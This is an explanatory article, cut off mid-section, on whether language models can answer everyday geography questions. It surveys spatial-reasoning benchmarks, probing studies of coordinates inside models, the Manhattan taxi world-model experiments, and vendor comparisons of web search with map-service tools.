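# Language models and everyday geography: landmark directions, nearby amenities, routes and travel times

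## The questions and the knowledge they call for

Everyday geographic questions are about how real places relate to one another, such as which way the station is from the hotel, whether there is a pharmacy nearby, or how long the drive to the airport takes. People answer them from memory, a paper map or, most often now, a phone. They also ask large language models, which are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply. A language model working alone has no map to consult, so anything it gets right about streets and landmarks comes from what people have written about them. Researchers disagree about how much geography a model can learn this way.

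Five kinds of question cover much of what a traveller wants to know. Quan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Spatiotemporal Reasoning in LLMs and Reasoning Models*, wrote examples of each for STARK, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with an answer key) from the University of California, Los Angeles. Lightly reworded, they run:

- Is the Statue of Liberty north-west of the Empire State Building?
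- Is there a hospital within 200 metres of Santa Monica Pier, near Los Angeles?
- Does this route from Lombard Street in San Francisco to the Golden Gate Bridge pass San Francisco International Airport? (Ten lines of driving directions come with the question.)
- Can a driver who leaves Los Angeles International Airport at 9:12 and averages 47.8 km/h reach Santa Monica Pier by 9:26?
- A driver sets out from Fisherman's Wharf for the Golden Gate Bridge at 10:00, and the trip takes about 19 minutes. Would the driver have seen an accident that happened between 9:42 and 9:57 on the stretch from Bay Street to a point on Highway 101?

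The answer to all five happens to be no. Below, a landmark is a named place, such as the Statue of Liberty, that anyone answering the question is expected to know. An amenity is an everyday facility, such as a hospital, police station or café, that may or may not be near a landmark.

### Recall, relation, comparison

Whatever their subject, the questions require the same three steps: recall where things are, work out a relation between them, and compare that relation with a category or a threshold. For the drive from the airport to the pier, fourteen minutes at 47.8 km/h covers about 11.2 kilometres, so the answer depends on whether the road is longer than that. The airport and the pier are already about 11 kilometres apart in a straight line, and no road runs straight between them.

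| Question | Recall | Relation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Positions of both landmarks | Bearing from one to the other | The compass sector that contains the bearing |
| Amenity | Position of the landmark and of every hospital around it | Distance to the nearest hospital | 200 metres |
| Passing a place | Course of the streets on the route; position of the airport | Closest approach of the route to the airport | Near enough to count as passing |
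| Deadline | The roads between the two places and their length | Travel time | Minutes available |
| Stretch of road | Where the stretch falls along the route | When the car is on it | The time window of the accident |

How accurate the recall has to be depends on the comparison. The Empire State Building stands roughly 6.6 kilometres north and 5 kilometres east of the Statue of Liberty, so someone who misplaced it by as much as two kilometres would still put it to the north-east. With the same error in a hospital's location, they could not reliably say whether it was within 200 metres of the pier. It is also harder to know that there is no hospital in that area than that there is one, because this requires knowledge of everything within the 200 metres rather than of a single hospital.

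*LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set in West Lafayette, Indiana, counts the operations needed to answer each question. Locating a named place on the map is one operation, and so is each search or measurement. Finding the compass direction from a restaurant to a university building, or the length of a bicycle ride between two named places, therefore takes three operations, while finding the five supermarkets nearest to a school takes two. The benchmark separately counts phrases that no map database could look up directly, such as "B-Dubs" for a restaurant or "a short bike ride" for a distance. One of the harder questions, how far it is by bike from the barbershop next to a certain grocery to the hotel inside "PMU", requires five operations and contains three phrases to interpret. Real users do write like that, and a model can misinterpret the nickname before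 it starts on the geography.

### Relations in place of numbers

Qualitative spatial reasoning uses relations such as "north-east of", "near" or "passes by" instead of exact coordinates. Frank's *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning about Cardinal Directions*, an early formal treatment, describes it as reasoning over variables with only a few possible values. The paper accepts the loss of precision because people do not always want precision and often do not have it.

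The usual method for finding directions starts with the bearing, the angle from one point to another measured clockwise from north. The circle is divided into eight compass sectors of 45 degrees each. North runs from 337.5 degrees through zero to 22.5, north-east from 22.5 to 67.5, and so on. The Empire State Building is 6.6 kilometres north and 5 kilometres east of the Statue of Liberty, so the tangent of the bearing from the statue is 5/6.6. That gives a bearing of about 37 degrees, which is north-east. Swapping the two landmarks adds 180 degrees, which makes 217, or south-west, so "north-west" is wrong in either order.

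Frank calls these sectors cones, since each widens with distance from the observer. They are one convention among several. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026), which tests language models on formal systems of spatial relations, includes a system in which "north" holds only for points on the line due north, and everything between due north and due east counts as north-east. A landmark at a bearing of five degrees is north under the sector rule and north-east under that system, so whoever writes the answer key has to choose a convention.

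Logicians call a system of this sort a qualitative calculus, and *A Survey of Qualitative Spatial and Temporal Calculi* (Dylla, Lee and colleagues, 2016) catalogues the existing ones. These calculi derive new relations from known ones without going back to coordinates. Frank wanted to find the direction from A to C given the directions from A to B and from B to C. Sometimes the answer is clear. If B is north of A and C is north of B, then C is north of A. In other cases the result contains little information. For example, New York is east of San Francisco, and San Francisco is west of Philadelphia. From these two facts, Frank's rules give only the conclusion that New York and Philadelphia are too close together to have a direction between them, whereas the two cities' coordinates would give the direction.

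Ordinary prose contains many statements like "just north of the park". If a model trained on such prose answers one direction question correctly, that doesn't show how it produced the answer. It might have chained several of these statements together, compared something like stored positions, or repeated a sentence from its training data.

The remaining relations are less precise. "Within a distance of" compares a straight-line distance with a threshold, but it doesn't specify where a large landmark begins. Quan and colleagues mention a police station within 500 metres of Central Park. The park is about 800 metres wide, so a circle of that radius around its centre barely reaches the streets on either side, while the area within 500 metres of its edge includes a good part of Manhattan. "Passes by" specifies no distance. A road along the front of a building passes it, but whether a road two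 blocks away does is a matter of opinion unless the test fixes a distance.

Everyday questions need three relations between time intervals: before, during and after. James Allen's interval algebra of 1983, the standard formal system, distinguishes thirteen, with separate names for intervals that touch, overlap, or share a start or an end. The accident near the Golden Gate Bridge ended at 9:57 and the drive began at 10:00, so the accident came before the drive, and the times alone are enough to answer the question. If the accident had instead lasted from 10:05 to 10:10, the answer would also depend on where along the route the car was five to ten minutes into the drive.

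### Landmark, route and survey knowledge

Psychologists already had terms for these kinds of knowledge. In 1975, Alexander Siegel and Sheldon White proposed that people learn a new environment in three stages. They first gain landmark knowledge, the ability to recognise distinctive places. They then gain route knowledge, the sequence of turns that joins those places. Finally, they gain survey knowledge, a map-like grasp of the whole layout that lets them work out shortcuts and paths they have never walked.

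A visitor to London who can recognise St Paul's Cathedral, Tate Modern and the London Eye has landmark knowledge. If the visitor walks from St Paul's over the footbridge to Tate Modern one day, and from Tate Modern along the river to the London Eye on another, they gain route knowledge of each walk. If they can then stand at the London Eye and point north-east across the river towards St Paul's, without having walked that way, they have combined the two routes into survey knowledge. *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, a study of London taxi drivers, used a quick test of much the same ability, in which participants looked at a photograph of a famous London landmark and judged which of two others was closer to it in a straight line.

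Experimental evidence casts doubt on the idea that people acquire these kinds of knowledge in stages. Kim and Bock (2020), in *Acquisition of landmark, route, and survey knowledge in a wayfinding task*, had 60 adults walk three routes through a virtual city on a treadmill ten times and tested them after every round. Routes in earlier experiments were so easy that participants may have passed through all the stages before the first test, so Kim and Bock used harder ones, with 30 points at which to choose a direction. All three kinds of knowledge grew together from the first round. They warn that this result may not apply to people who learn from a map. The three kinds are still useful for describing what someone knows, regardless of the order in which they learned it.

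Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, applied the scheme to language models, labelling each of 17 tasks by the kind of knowledge it needs. As a control, they added a fourth label, geometric, for calculations on coordinates that require no knowledge of the world. Of the five everyday questions, the one about direction most clearly depends on survey knowledge. The hospital question needs it too, at the scale of a few streets. The question about passing a place needs route knowledge. The deadline question needs more than route knowledge as originally defined. *How sense-of-direction and learning intentionality relate to spatial knowledge acquisition* explains that Siegel and White's routes are sequences of movements without distances, so someone could know every turn from the airport to the pier without knowing how long the drive takes.

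Truong and colleagues cite 1982 work by Perry Thorndyke and Barbara Hayes-Roth, who found that people gain better route knowledge by moving through a place and better survey knowledge by studying a map. A language model trained on text has done neither, so these findings don't firmly predict which kind it should have.

### Where the correct answers come from

Most answer keys start from OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that volunteers build and maintain. Choudhary and colleagues took a snapshot of it for West Lafayette, with 494 points of interest in 35.7 square kilometres, and loaded it into a spatial database, which can find everything within a given distance of a point. For journeys they used GraphHopper, a routing engine that computes a path over a road network, along with its length and travel time. Quan and colleagues combined OpenStreetMap with ArcGIS, a commercial mapping system.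 Truong and colleagues needed only a list of cities with their coordinates, and computed distances and bearings by formula on a sphere of radius 6,371 kilometres. This method is more than accurate enough for the direction from one city to another, but it can't answer questions about streets.

These answer keys can differ from the real world. OpenStreetMap's name for the student union at Purdue University is not the one used on campus. A routing engine's travel times depend on assumed road speeds, a problem Quan and colleagues avoid by stating an average speed in the question. Coverage is a larger concern. Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGlobeQA*, point out that OpenStreetMap describes rich and urban areas more fully than poor and rural ones. To offset the imbalance, they spread their 46,060 questions over 201 countries and territories by income and population density, but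 sampling cannot add places missing from the map. Where coverage is poor, "there is no hospital within 200 metres" may mean only that nobody has mapped one.

### Three test conditions

In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, with no map, search or supplied facts. Truong and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that tools would hide the gaps and regional biases in what a model has learned, and that some uses have to run offline, quickly or in private. In a supplied-facts test, the prompt includes the coordinates or other necessary data, so the test measures only how well the model works out the answer from them. In a tool-use test, the model may run code, search, or call a map service.

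Comparing the conditions shows where an answer went wrong. If a model gets the direction of the Empire State Building wrong closed-book but right once the prompt includes both sets of coordinates, it lacked the facts. If it still fails, it made a mistake in the working or misread what the tester supplied. Böckling and colleagues put the same questions to models in all three conditions for this reason. They supply the facts in several formats, from structured data to plain sentences, to see whether the format matters. They also let models run code both on perfect facts and on whatever facts the models can find for themselves, which isolates the effect of imperfect searching.

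"Tool use" refers to very different kinds of help. The models that Quan and colleagues allowed to write Python could do exact geometry but had no map, so code could correct their calculations but not what they misremembered about places. A web search does roughly the reverse, supplying facts about places but not doing the calculations. The tools that Choudhary and colleagues built both look up the places and do the measuring, so the model has to understand the request and choose the right tool. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes a model that calls tools as it works from a system that gathers the relevant map data beforehand for the model to read. The second arrangement resembles the supplied-facts condition, except that the system may fail to gather the right data.

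Some questions also fall between the conditions. The question about the route past the airport includes the directions, and the one about the drive to the pier gives the average speed, so the model has some of the information it needs even in a "closed-book" run.

### Three views

One view is that language models have learned a map from text, in the sense that they hold usable positions for real places and can work out relations that no one wrote down. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's 2024 finding that models represent geographic coordinates internally is important evidence for this view. A second view is that models have learned about places but not how they connect, so they can describe a pier and an airport at length but give little reliable information about the road between them. A third, practical view is that the question should go to a map service because, as Choudhary and colleagues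 argue, spatial databases and routing engines already do these operations precisely. This view is compatible with the first, since a model's internal map may be real but too coarse to find a hospital.

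## Have models learned a map from text? The case for and against

People tend to write about neighbouring places together, so a model trained on enough text could in principle infer where places are. Copenhagen and Malmö are in different countries, but sentences about the bridge between them mention both. Other towns are mentioned together because they belong to the same municipality, were hit by the same flood or are part of the same development project. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, conjectured that many thousands of such mentions, combined, could yield a fairly detailed map. A single mention isn't enough to locate a town, but one that appears often with Malmö, sometimes with Hamburg and rarely with Naples is probably near the western Baltic, and similar evidence about Hamburg narrows down the location further.

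Text contains information about where places are, even when the places are fictional. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) cites work from 2012 that found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. It is harder to establish whether language models have learned this kind of information, and in what form. Much of the evidence comes from a technique called linear probing.

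### Reading a location out of a model

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. In Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, the list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe tests whether those numbers contain a place's location:

1. Run the name of a place, say "Fenway Park", through the model and record the activations on its last token at one layer.
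2. Do the same for thousands of other places with known coordinates, and set some of them aside.
3. For the rest, find 4,096 weights that bring the weighted sum of the activations as close as possible to the true latitude. Find another 4,096 for longitude.
4. Apply the weights to the places set aside, and compare the predictions with the truth.

The probe predicts latitude as b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆, where the a's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. A penalty on large weights reduces overfitting to the training places. The usual score is R², which equals 1 minus the probe's total squared error divided by the squared error from guessing the average location every time. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

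The probe does so little arithmetic that it can hardly work out geography by itself. If it predicts locations well for places it wasn't fitted on, the activations must already carry information about location in a simple form. A good fit doesn't show that the model uses this information or that the information amounts to a map.

Early results were poor. Liétard and colleagues probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all models from the late 2010s, on 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. The average error was between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, which is usually only accurate enough to get the continent right. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near, did about as well. But larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa beat smaller ones, which Liétard and colleagues took as a sign that the text contained more geography than these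 models had extracted.

Gurnee and Tegmark then tried much larger models on many more places. Their world list had 39,585 places, each with at least 5,000 Wikipedia page views over three years, and they added separate lists for the United States and New York City. These are the R² scores for the three Llama-2 models:

| Places | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
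| United States | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The world scores are the strongest evidence that models learn where places are. Probes that can fit curves scored almost no better than linear ones, so the model seems to represent location linearly. This information built up over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little difference, which suggests that the model computes a location even when it isn't asked for one.

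The probe did worse on New York, with an R² of 0.36. That leaves 64% of the squared error unexplained, and the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, so the typical error is about 80% of what it would be if the probe had put every school and bridge at the average position in the city. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that most of these places are obscure and that the largest model showed its biggest relative gain here. They expected that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities, which was only a guess, though a reasonable one in 2023.

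Gurnee and Tegmark also recognized that a probe could make a model appear to have a map when it doesn't. If the activations contain only a marker for "is in France", another for "is in Peru" and so on, the probe can attach each country's coordinates to its marker and put every French town in the middle of France. The resulting map looks good, but its coordinates come from the probe, not the model. To check for this, they refitted the probe with one whole country left out and asked it to place that country's towns. For each town they measured the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to the town's true position than its own prediction did. Lower is better, and chance gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B the figure rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out, still far better than chance. The towns usually landed in the right direction but at the wrong distance. With New York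 boroughs left out, the figure rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to guessing. They call the country result weak evidence for a real map, since the model might hold markers for regions that cross national borders.

Their other check came closer to showing that the model uses location. They found single neurons in Llama-2 whose activity tracked a place's location. Switching off one of them made Llama-2-7B worse at predicting climate codes for tropical towns, and switching off another made it worse at finishing sentences such as one calling Mount Etna among the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. So the model draws on something like location when it predicts text. But the predictions that worsened most were about climate and region, which don't require knowing what direction one town is from another.

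### Asking about coordinates

Researchers have also questioned models without looking inside them. In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, Bhandari (2023) prompted models for city locations and used multidimensional scaling, a method that arranges points on a plane to fit the relations between them. Bhandari concluded that model size alone wasn't enough and that more sophisticated models did better.

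Coordinates alone proved a poor way to draw geographic knowledge out of a language model. In *GeoLLM*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023) further trained GPT-3.5 to estimate figures such as population density and average wealth for a given spot. Given only the coordinates of a point on Sixth Avenue in Manhattan, the model put the population density at 5.2 on a scale that runs to 9.9, when the right answer was 9.0. It answered 9.0 when also given the address and a list of ten nearby places, with the distance and direction of each. Across the tests, information about nearby places made the model's score 3.3 times as high as coordinates alone. With 10,000 training examples, its estimates of population density correlated with the true values at r² = 0.78, compared with 0.68 for estimates from satellite images of night-time lights and 0.36 for values copied from the nearest known points.

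This shows that GPT-3.5 had learned a lot about places, and that names drew out this knowledge much better than numbers did. It's weaker evidence for a map than it first appears, because the prompt supplied the layout, including details like "0.7 km North: Columbus Circle", and the model supplied what people have written about midtown Manhattan. The result also fits the second view from the previous section, that models know places but not how they connect.

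*How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?*, an August 2025 post by a blogger called henry, tested dozens of models with bare coordinates. Henry took points from all over the globe, mostly two degrees apart (about 220 kilometres at the equator), and asked each model whether each point was over land or water. Every question was sent separately, so the model answered without seeing its other answers. Where a model's maker published the probabilities behind its answers, henry used the probability of "Land" to shade the map. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, with half a billion parameters, called everything land. The map from a model three times that size showed a vague land mass in the north-east. At 7 billion parameters the Americas were separate from Eurasia, and Africa and South America appeared in still larger models. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 produced recognisable,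 fairly crisp world maps. Willison (2025), in a blog note of the same title, picked out Gemini 2.5 Flash's map as one of the better ones.

A commenter objected that the models might not have learned a map and might instead be looking up memorised coordinates, since training data includes public tables of them, such as GeoNames. henry replied that rote memory should produce specks of land around well-known cities, whereas the smaller models produced large smooth ovals. Truong and colleagues found that random shifts of up to a kilometre barely changed how well models matched coordinates to places, which also counts against exact lookup.

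The smooth shapes rule out the crudest kind of memorising, but they don't show where the shape came from, since a model that had fitted a rough curve through a table of coordinates would also draw ovals. The exercise also doesn't connect a landmark's name to a position, which everyday questions require. Another commenter worried that the maps may understate what a model could do with names, since a person who can sketch the world from memory might still do badly if asked about 15° north, 12° east.

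The same difficulty affects a more recent test. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three fairly small open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B) coordinates in Los Angeles and London, asked them to describe each location, and scored each description by its similarity to one written by an Airbnb host there. Before any extra training, two of the models scored worse than a description picked at random from other listings, and Gemma 4 scored only slightly better. These results may partly reflect style, because Airbnb hosts had also written the random descriptions, while the models had to guess the style as well as the place.

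Chu and colleagues trained the models on listings from some parts of each city and tested them on the parts they had left out. The trained models beat a method that simply copied the four nearest listings, so they had learned some pattern that also applied in new areas. They did even better when locations were given as a continuous code, in which nearby points have similar numbers, rather than as written digits. So a language model can learn to fill gaps in a city from scattered descriptions, but these models seem not to have learned to do this much from ordinary training, at least not in a way that shows when they are given coordinates.

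### How much of the score is just the country?

The most serious challenge to the probing results comes from *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026). Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe to Gurnee and Tegmark's places, but used fixed Word2Vec-type word vectors instead of a language model's activations. These vectors are built without a language model and summarize which words tend to appear near a given word. The vector for a place name is the average of the vectors for its words. The probes still scored between 0.50 and 0.59.

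Ordinary vocabulary accounts for much of that. Places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", which people use in India and Australia, while places further west have vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can add up thousands of such hints, even though none of these words specifies a location.

Llama-2-7B scored about 0.88, much higher than the word vectors. To find out what explained the extra accuracy, Barenholtz built a baseline that used only each place's country and always predicted the average position for that country. It scored 0.96 on latitude and 0.97 on longitude, higher than Llama-2, so the country alone is enough for an almost perfect score on this test. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and the correlations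 for the word vectors were near zero.

Barenholtz also left out whole continents, and there every method did worse than guessing the average. This is compatible with Gurnee and Tegmark's result with countries, because a probe trained without France still has data from Spain, Belgium and Germany, while one trained without Europe has no data from nearby places. Some of the failure may also come from predicting flat coordinates, which put Alaska and eastern Siberia at opposite edges of the map. jacob_drori, in *there is a globe in your llm*, looked for three-dimensional positions on a globe instead, because a globe represents distances more accurately.

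How much is left for the map, then? Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score between a floor, which is what simple information already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with everything available. The share of the gap that the model recovers is

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Llama-2-7B scores 0.88 on latitude, compared with 0.47 for the GloVe word vectors. Measured from the GloVe baseline, it closes (0.88 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 77%, of the gap to a perfect score, which is impressive. Measured from the country-only baseline of 0.96, it closes none of the gap, because its score is lower. The disagreement over Gurnee and Tegmark's finding is largely about which baseline to use. Telling Peru from Poland is real geographic knowledge that a model had to learn, but it doesn't help a visitor in one city who wants to know which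 way to walk.

Half of Llama-2-7B's predictions fell within about 760 kilometres of the right place, but the Statue of Liberty and the Empire State Building are only about 8 kilometres apart. Barenholtz notes that this was the largest model in the comparison, and that much larger ones may hold more than a coarse sorting of places. Llama-2 was three years old by then, so these figures are a poor guide to what a late-2026 model holds.

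### Half a million pairs

Another argument against a learned map is that people write down few of the directions between landmarks. A thousand landmarks make 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. A guidebook might say that a museum is just north of the park, or across the river from the cathedral, but nobody writes out its direction from the other 998 landmarks. For most pairs, a model that relied on statements it had read would have to chain several together, and chains lose information quickly, as Frank's example of New York and Philadelphia showed. The problem is worse at street level, because Manhattan's roughly 4,600 intersections make more than ten million pairs.

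The same arithmetic is also the best reason to expect a map. Two coordinates for each of the thousand landmarks make 2,000 numbers, which determine the direction and straight-line distance for all 499,500 pairs. Training pushes a model to predict a vast amount of text with a limited number of parameters. Storing positions takes much less capacity than storing pairs, so if a model can learn the positions at all, training should favor keeping them.

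Given the number of pairs, a model without a map should fail on most of them. A tester can check whether models do, but the count alone doesn't show that they lack a map.

Even if a probe finds locations in a model's activations, the model might not use them to answer a question such as "Which way is the station?" Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this, and their neuron experiments are only partial evidence that the model uses them. A proper test would have to change the position that the model holds for a landmark and check whether its answers about directions change to match. Researchers have done this, but only for a model that had learned one city and nothing else.

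### The taxi model

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models from scratch on journeys through Manhattan. Each journey consisted of a starting intersection, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "south-west", and the model learned to predict the next move. They prepared three kinds of journey: shortest routes, shortest routes slightly altered to imitate traffic, and 91 million random walks.

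The models appeared to navigate very well. For new pairs of intersections, between 96% and 99% of their routes used only real streets, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues argued that a model can easily achieve this kind of success without a map. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand spaces high. A program that picks columns at random, without seeing the board, will make legal moves more than 99% of the time, because columns are hardly ever full. They therefore used a stricter test, checking whether a model allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection when the destination was also the same. The model trained on shortest routes did so 10% of the time, and the model trained on random walks 50%. The street map they reconstructed from the random-walk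 model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so a few random mistakes don't fully explain the faulty map.

They then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen move with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the share of valid journeys from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model did far better, completing 74% of its journeys validly even when three moves in four were random detours.

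This model's failures may not carry over to large language models, because it was trained only on rides. Its data contained no street names, addresses or sentences about Central Park, while a large language model's training text covers the same streets in directions, news reports, property listings and tables of coordinates. But the random-walk data came to 4.7 billion tokens about fewer than 10,000 streets, or roughly 480,000 tokens per street, which is more than is written about any ordinary side street. Vafa and colleagues also applied their test to general language models, using puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the answer, but scored 0.21 out of 1 on treating equivalent sets of clues as equivalent.

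The stronger reply came two years later, when Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk version of the taxi model and found an accurate street map in its activations. They could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections they tested. They also showed that the model uses this information. In 200 test cases, they edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection next to the goal. The model then chose the right move for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections instead. The model also tracked the compass direction to the destination, and when they forced that direction to north or south, the taxi went that way.

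Beckmann and colleagues attribute the flyovers to errors in how the model represents its current position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. Late in a long journey, when the goal is still far away, the pattern for the current intersection weakens and another can replace it. The model then makes a move that would be legal at a different intersection. Few training journeys were still far from the goal that late, but many in Vafa and colleagues' tests were. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of journeys without an impossible move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under heavy detours rose from 63% to 72%. More than a quarter of the detour journeys still failed, so position errors may not be the full explanation.

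This is good evidence that a model trained only on sequences can form a map and use it to navigate. It also means that absurd routes don't prove that a model has no map, which weakens the most quoted conclusion of the 2024 paper. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result on a small scale, in which a model trained on paths through a grid developed separate horizontal and vertical coordinates.

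But this evidence for a map applies only to the model trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify just 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on altered shortest routes. (Vafa and colleagues, using a different probe scored over journeys, had found the position about nine times in ten, so the exact figures depend on the method.) Both of these models also failed badly when faced with detours. People who write down directions are nearly always describing a sensible way to get somewhere. If written directions affect a language model the way shortest routes affected these models, it would learn to repeat good directions without learning how the streets connect.

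### Evidence that would separate the views

The cleanest test uses pairs of places that no text mentions together, such as a branch library and a small chapel on opposite sides of a city. If the model has learned where each place is, its accuracy should depend on how well it has located them and how far apart they are, regardless of whether anyone has ever compared them. If it relies on statements it has read, its accuracy should drop sharply for pairs that never appear together. Checking this properly requires the training text, which the leading companies don't publish, so open models with published training text are better subjects.

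The pairs should also be ones for which guessing from the country or district gives the wrong answer. Barenholtz recommends items whose location differs from what their names and associations suggest. Windsor, Ontario, lies south of Detroit, although Canada as a whole lies north of the United States. People often repeat that fact, so a model may have read it, and less famous cases would be more useful.

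Asking the question in reverse is an easier test and works on any model. If the library is north-east of the chapel, the chapel is south-west of the library, and a model that works out both answers from the same two positions will be consistent even when the positions are wrong. Consistent errors would therefore point to a distorted map, while contradictions would suggest that the model is using something other than positions, or reading them unreliably. The two questions have to go into separate conversations, because otherwise the model can get the second answer by reversing the first. Reasoning models may also write out coordinates for both places and calculate the direction. Consistent answers then show only that the model recalled the same coordinates twice, though doing that for obscure places would itself be some evidence of a map.

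Detours test whether a model has learned how places connect as well as where they are. A tester can ask for a route, close a bridge that the route uses, and ask again. A model that has only learned common directions will do badly once the usual way is shut. Given Beckmann and colleagues' work, though, one failed detour isn't enough to conclude that the model has no map, because it may have failed to track its position along the route. The tester can check this by repeating the question and stating the current street corner after each turn. If the routes become valid, the model had learned the streets but failed to track its position. If the routes still include turns between streets that don't meet, the model has learned the connections wrongly or not at all.

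## The case for asking a map service instead of the model

A language model's information about roads comes from its training text, so even a model that had learned every street in a city would have no record of a bridge closure this morning. Map companies keep updating their road networks and traffic speeds. This is the simplest argument for using the model to interpret the traveller's request and a map service to work out the answer.

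HERE Technologies (2026), which sells maps and routing to other companies, goes further and argues that distance, connection and current traffic all have to be computed from map data, and that a model built to predict text can only approximate the results. To find the closest bakery to Gunnersbury Park in London, a program has to locate the park, list the candidate bakeries, measure the road distance to each and pick the shortest. A model that draws on reviews may name a good bakery nearby that isn't the closest. The arrival time for a drive from Luton to London depends on current traffic, roadworks and closures, and a model can give only a typical figure.

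HERE doesn't name a model or count failures, so its examples show what kinds of error to expect but not how common they are. A model can compute a direction by recalling two sets of coordinates and working through the formula for a bearing, so the claim that text prediction can't do geometry is too strong. The point about data is much harder to answer, because a model can't learn from its training text how fast traffic is moving out of Luton now.

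A person or a model also has to decide what the question means before a map service can help. Asked for an Italian restaurant halfway between Notting Hill and Westminster, HERE would find the midpoint of the two places and compare restaurants' locations with it. But two friends travelling from either end probably want equal journey times, and the best meeting point for that may be somewhere else.

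### What Mapbox measured

Mapbox's *From answers to addresses* measures how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed on identical prompts with either ordinary web search or Mapbox's own tools. Mapbox sells location data and routing, and it chose the questions, so these are a vendor's results, though it has published the scripts.

Web search was a poor source of coordinates in one test. GPT-5.5 gave coordinates for all 26 places, but for only 38% of them when the prompt allowed only coordinates that a source had stated. Web pages print addresses but rarely coordinates, so the model had made up many of its answers or taken them from whatever listing seemed to match. The median error was about 270 metres, and eight of the 26 results belonged to a different business with a similar name, more than a kilometre away. Mapbox didn't put its own coordinates through the same check, so the test is evidence against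 web search but little evidence of how accurate Mapbox is.

Mapbox tested whether GPT-5.5 could tell if one Milwaukee address was within a 15-minute walk of another. The addresses are about 890 metres apart, separated by a river and a rail corridor with no pedestrian crossing. With web search, the model wrongly answered yes in 9 of 18 runs, usually estimating 12 to 14 minutes, which is about right for a straight-line walk. With Mapbox's tools, it answered no every time. The tools compute an isochrone, the outline of the area a person can reach in a given time along real paths, and the second address falls well outside it. Mapbox's routing estimates the walk at 22.8 minutes.

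That is a single case, picked because the two methods disagree. On a similar question about Pike Place Market and the Space Needle in Seattle, both gave the right answer, and Mapbox accepts that on most questions both are right more often than not. Web search also put three Manhattan buildings in the correct order of walking time from Grand Central Terminal. But its 10-minute estimate for the walk to the Empire State Building came from the building's marketing page, and the routed time was 15 minutes.

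The map tools also cost less to use. A travel-time question cost a median of 4.5 cents with web search and 0.9 cents with Mapbox, mostly because a model searching the web has to read whole pages to find one figure. These results don't show that Mapbox is better than other map services, since Mapbox didn't test any others.

### One question, step by step

*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that use map tools, includes a question about whether someone in Cape Town can leave the Victoria Wharf Shopping Centre, stop at the Grand Pavilion for a meeting of about 20 minutes, and reach GOLD Restaurant within 28 minutes in total. The meeting leaves about eight minutes for both journeys.

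The model first has to extract the names of the three places from the sentence, along with the order of the stops, the length of the meeting and the deadline. It then searches for each name. A search for "Grand Pavilion" may return several places, and if the model picks the wrong one, the later results will be wrong without any error message.

Next it needs coordinates, which normally come with the search result. A shopping centre is large, and a point in the middle of the building can be far from where a visitor walks out or a driver parks. At a walking speed of 5 km/h, an error of 270 metres amounts to more than three minutes of walking, a large part of the eight available.

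The model then requests two routes, one from the shopping centre to the meeting and one from the meeting to the restaurant, because a single direct route would leave out the stop. It also has to decide whether the person is walking or driving, which the question doesn't specify, and a driving time depends on when the trip starts. In *MapEval*, Dihan, Hassan and colleagues (2025) found that models left out required settings, entered values the service couldn't use, or repeated a failed request endlessly.

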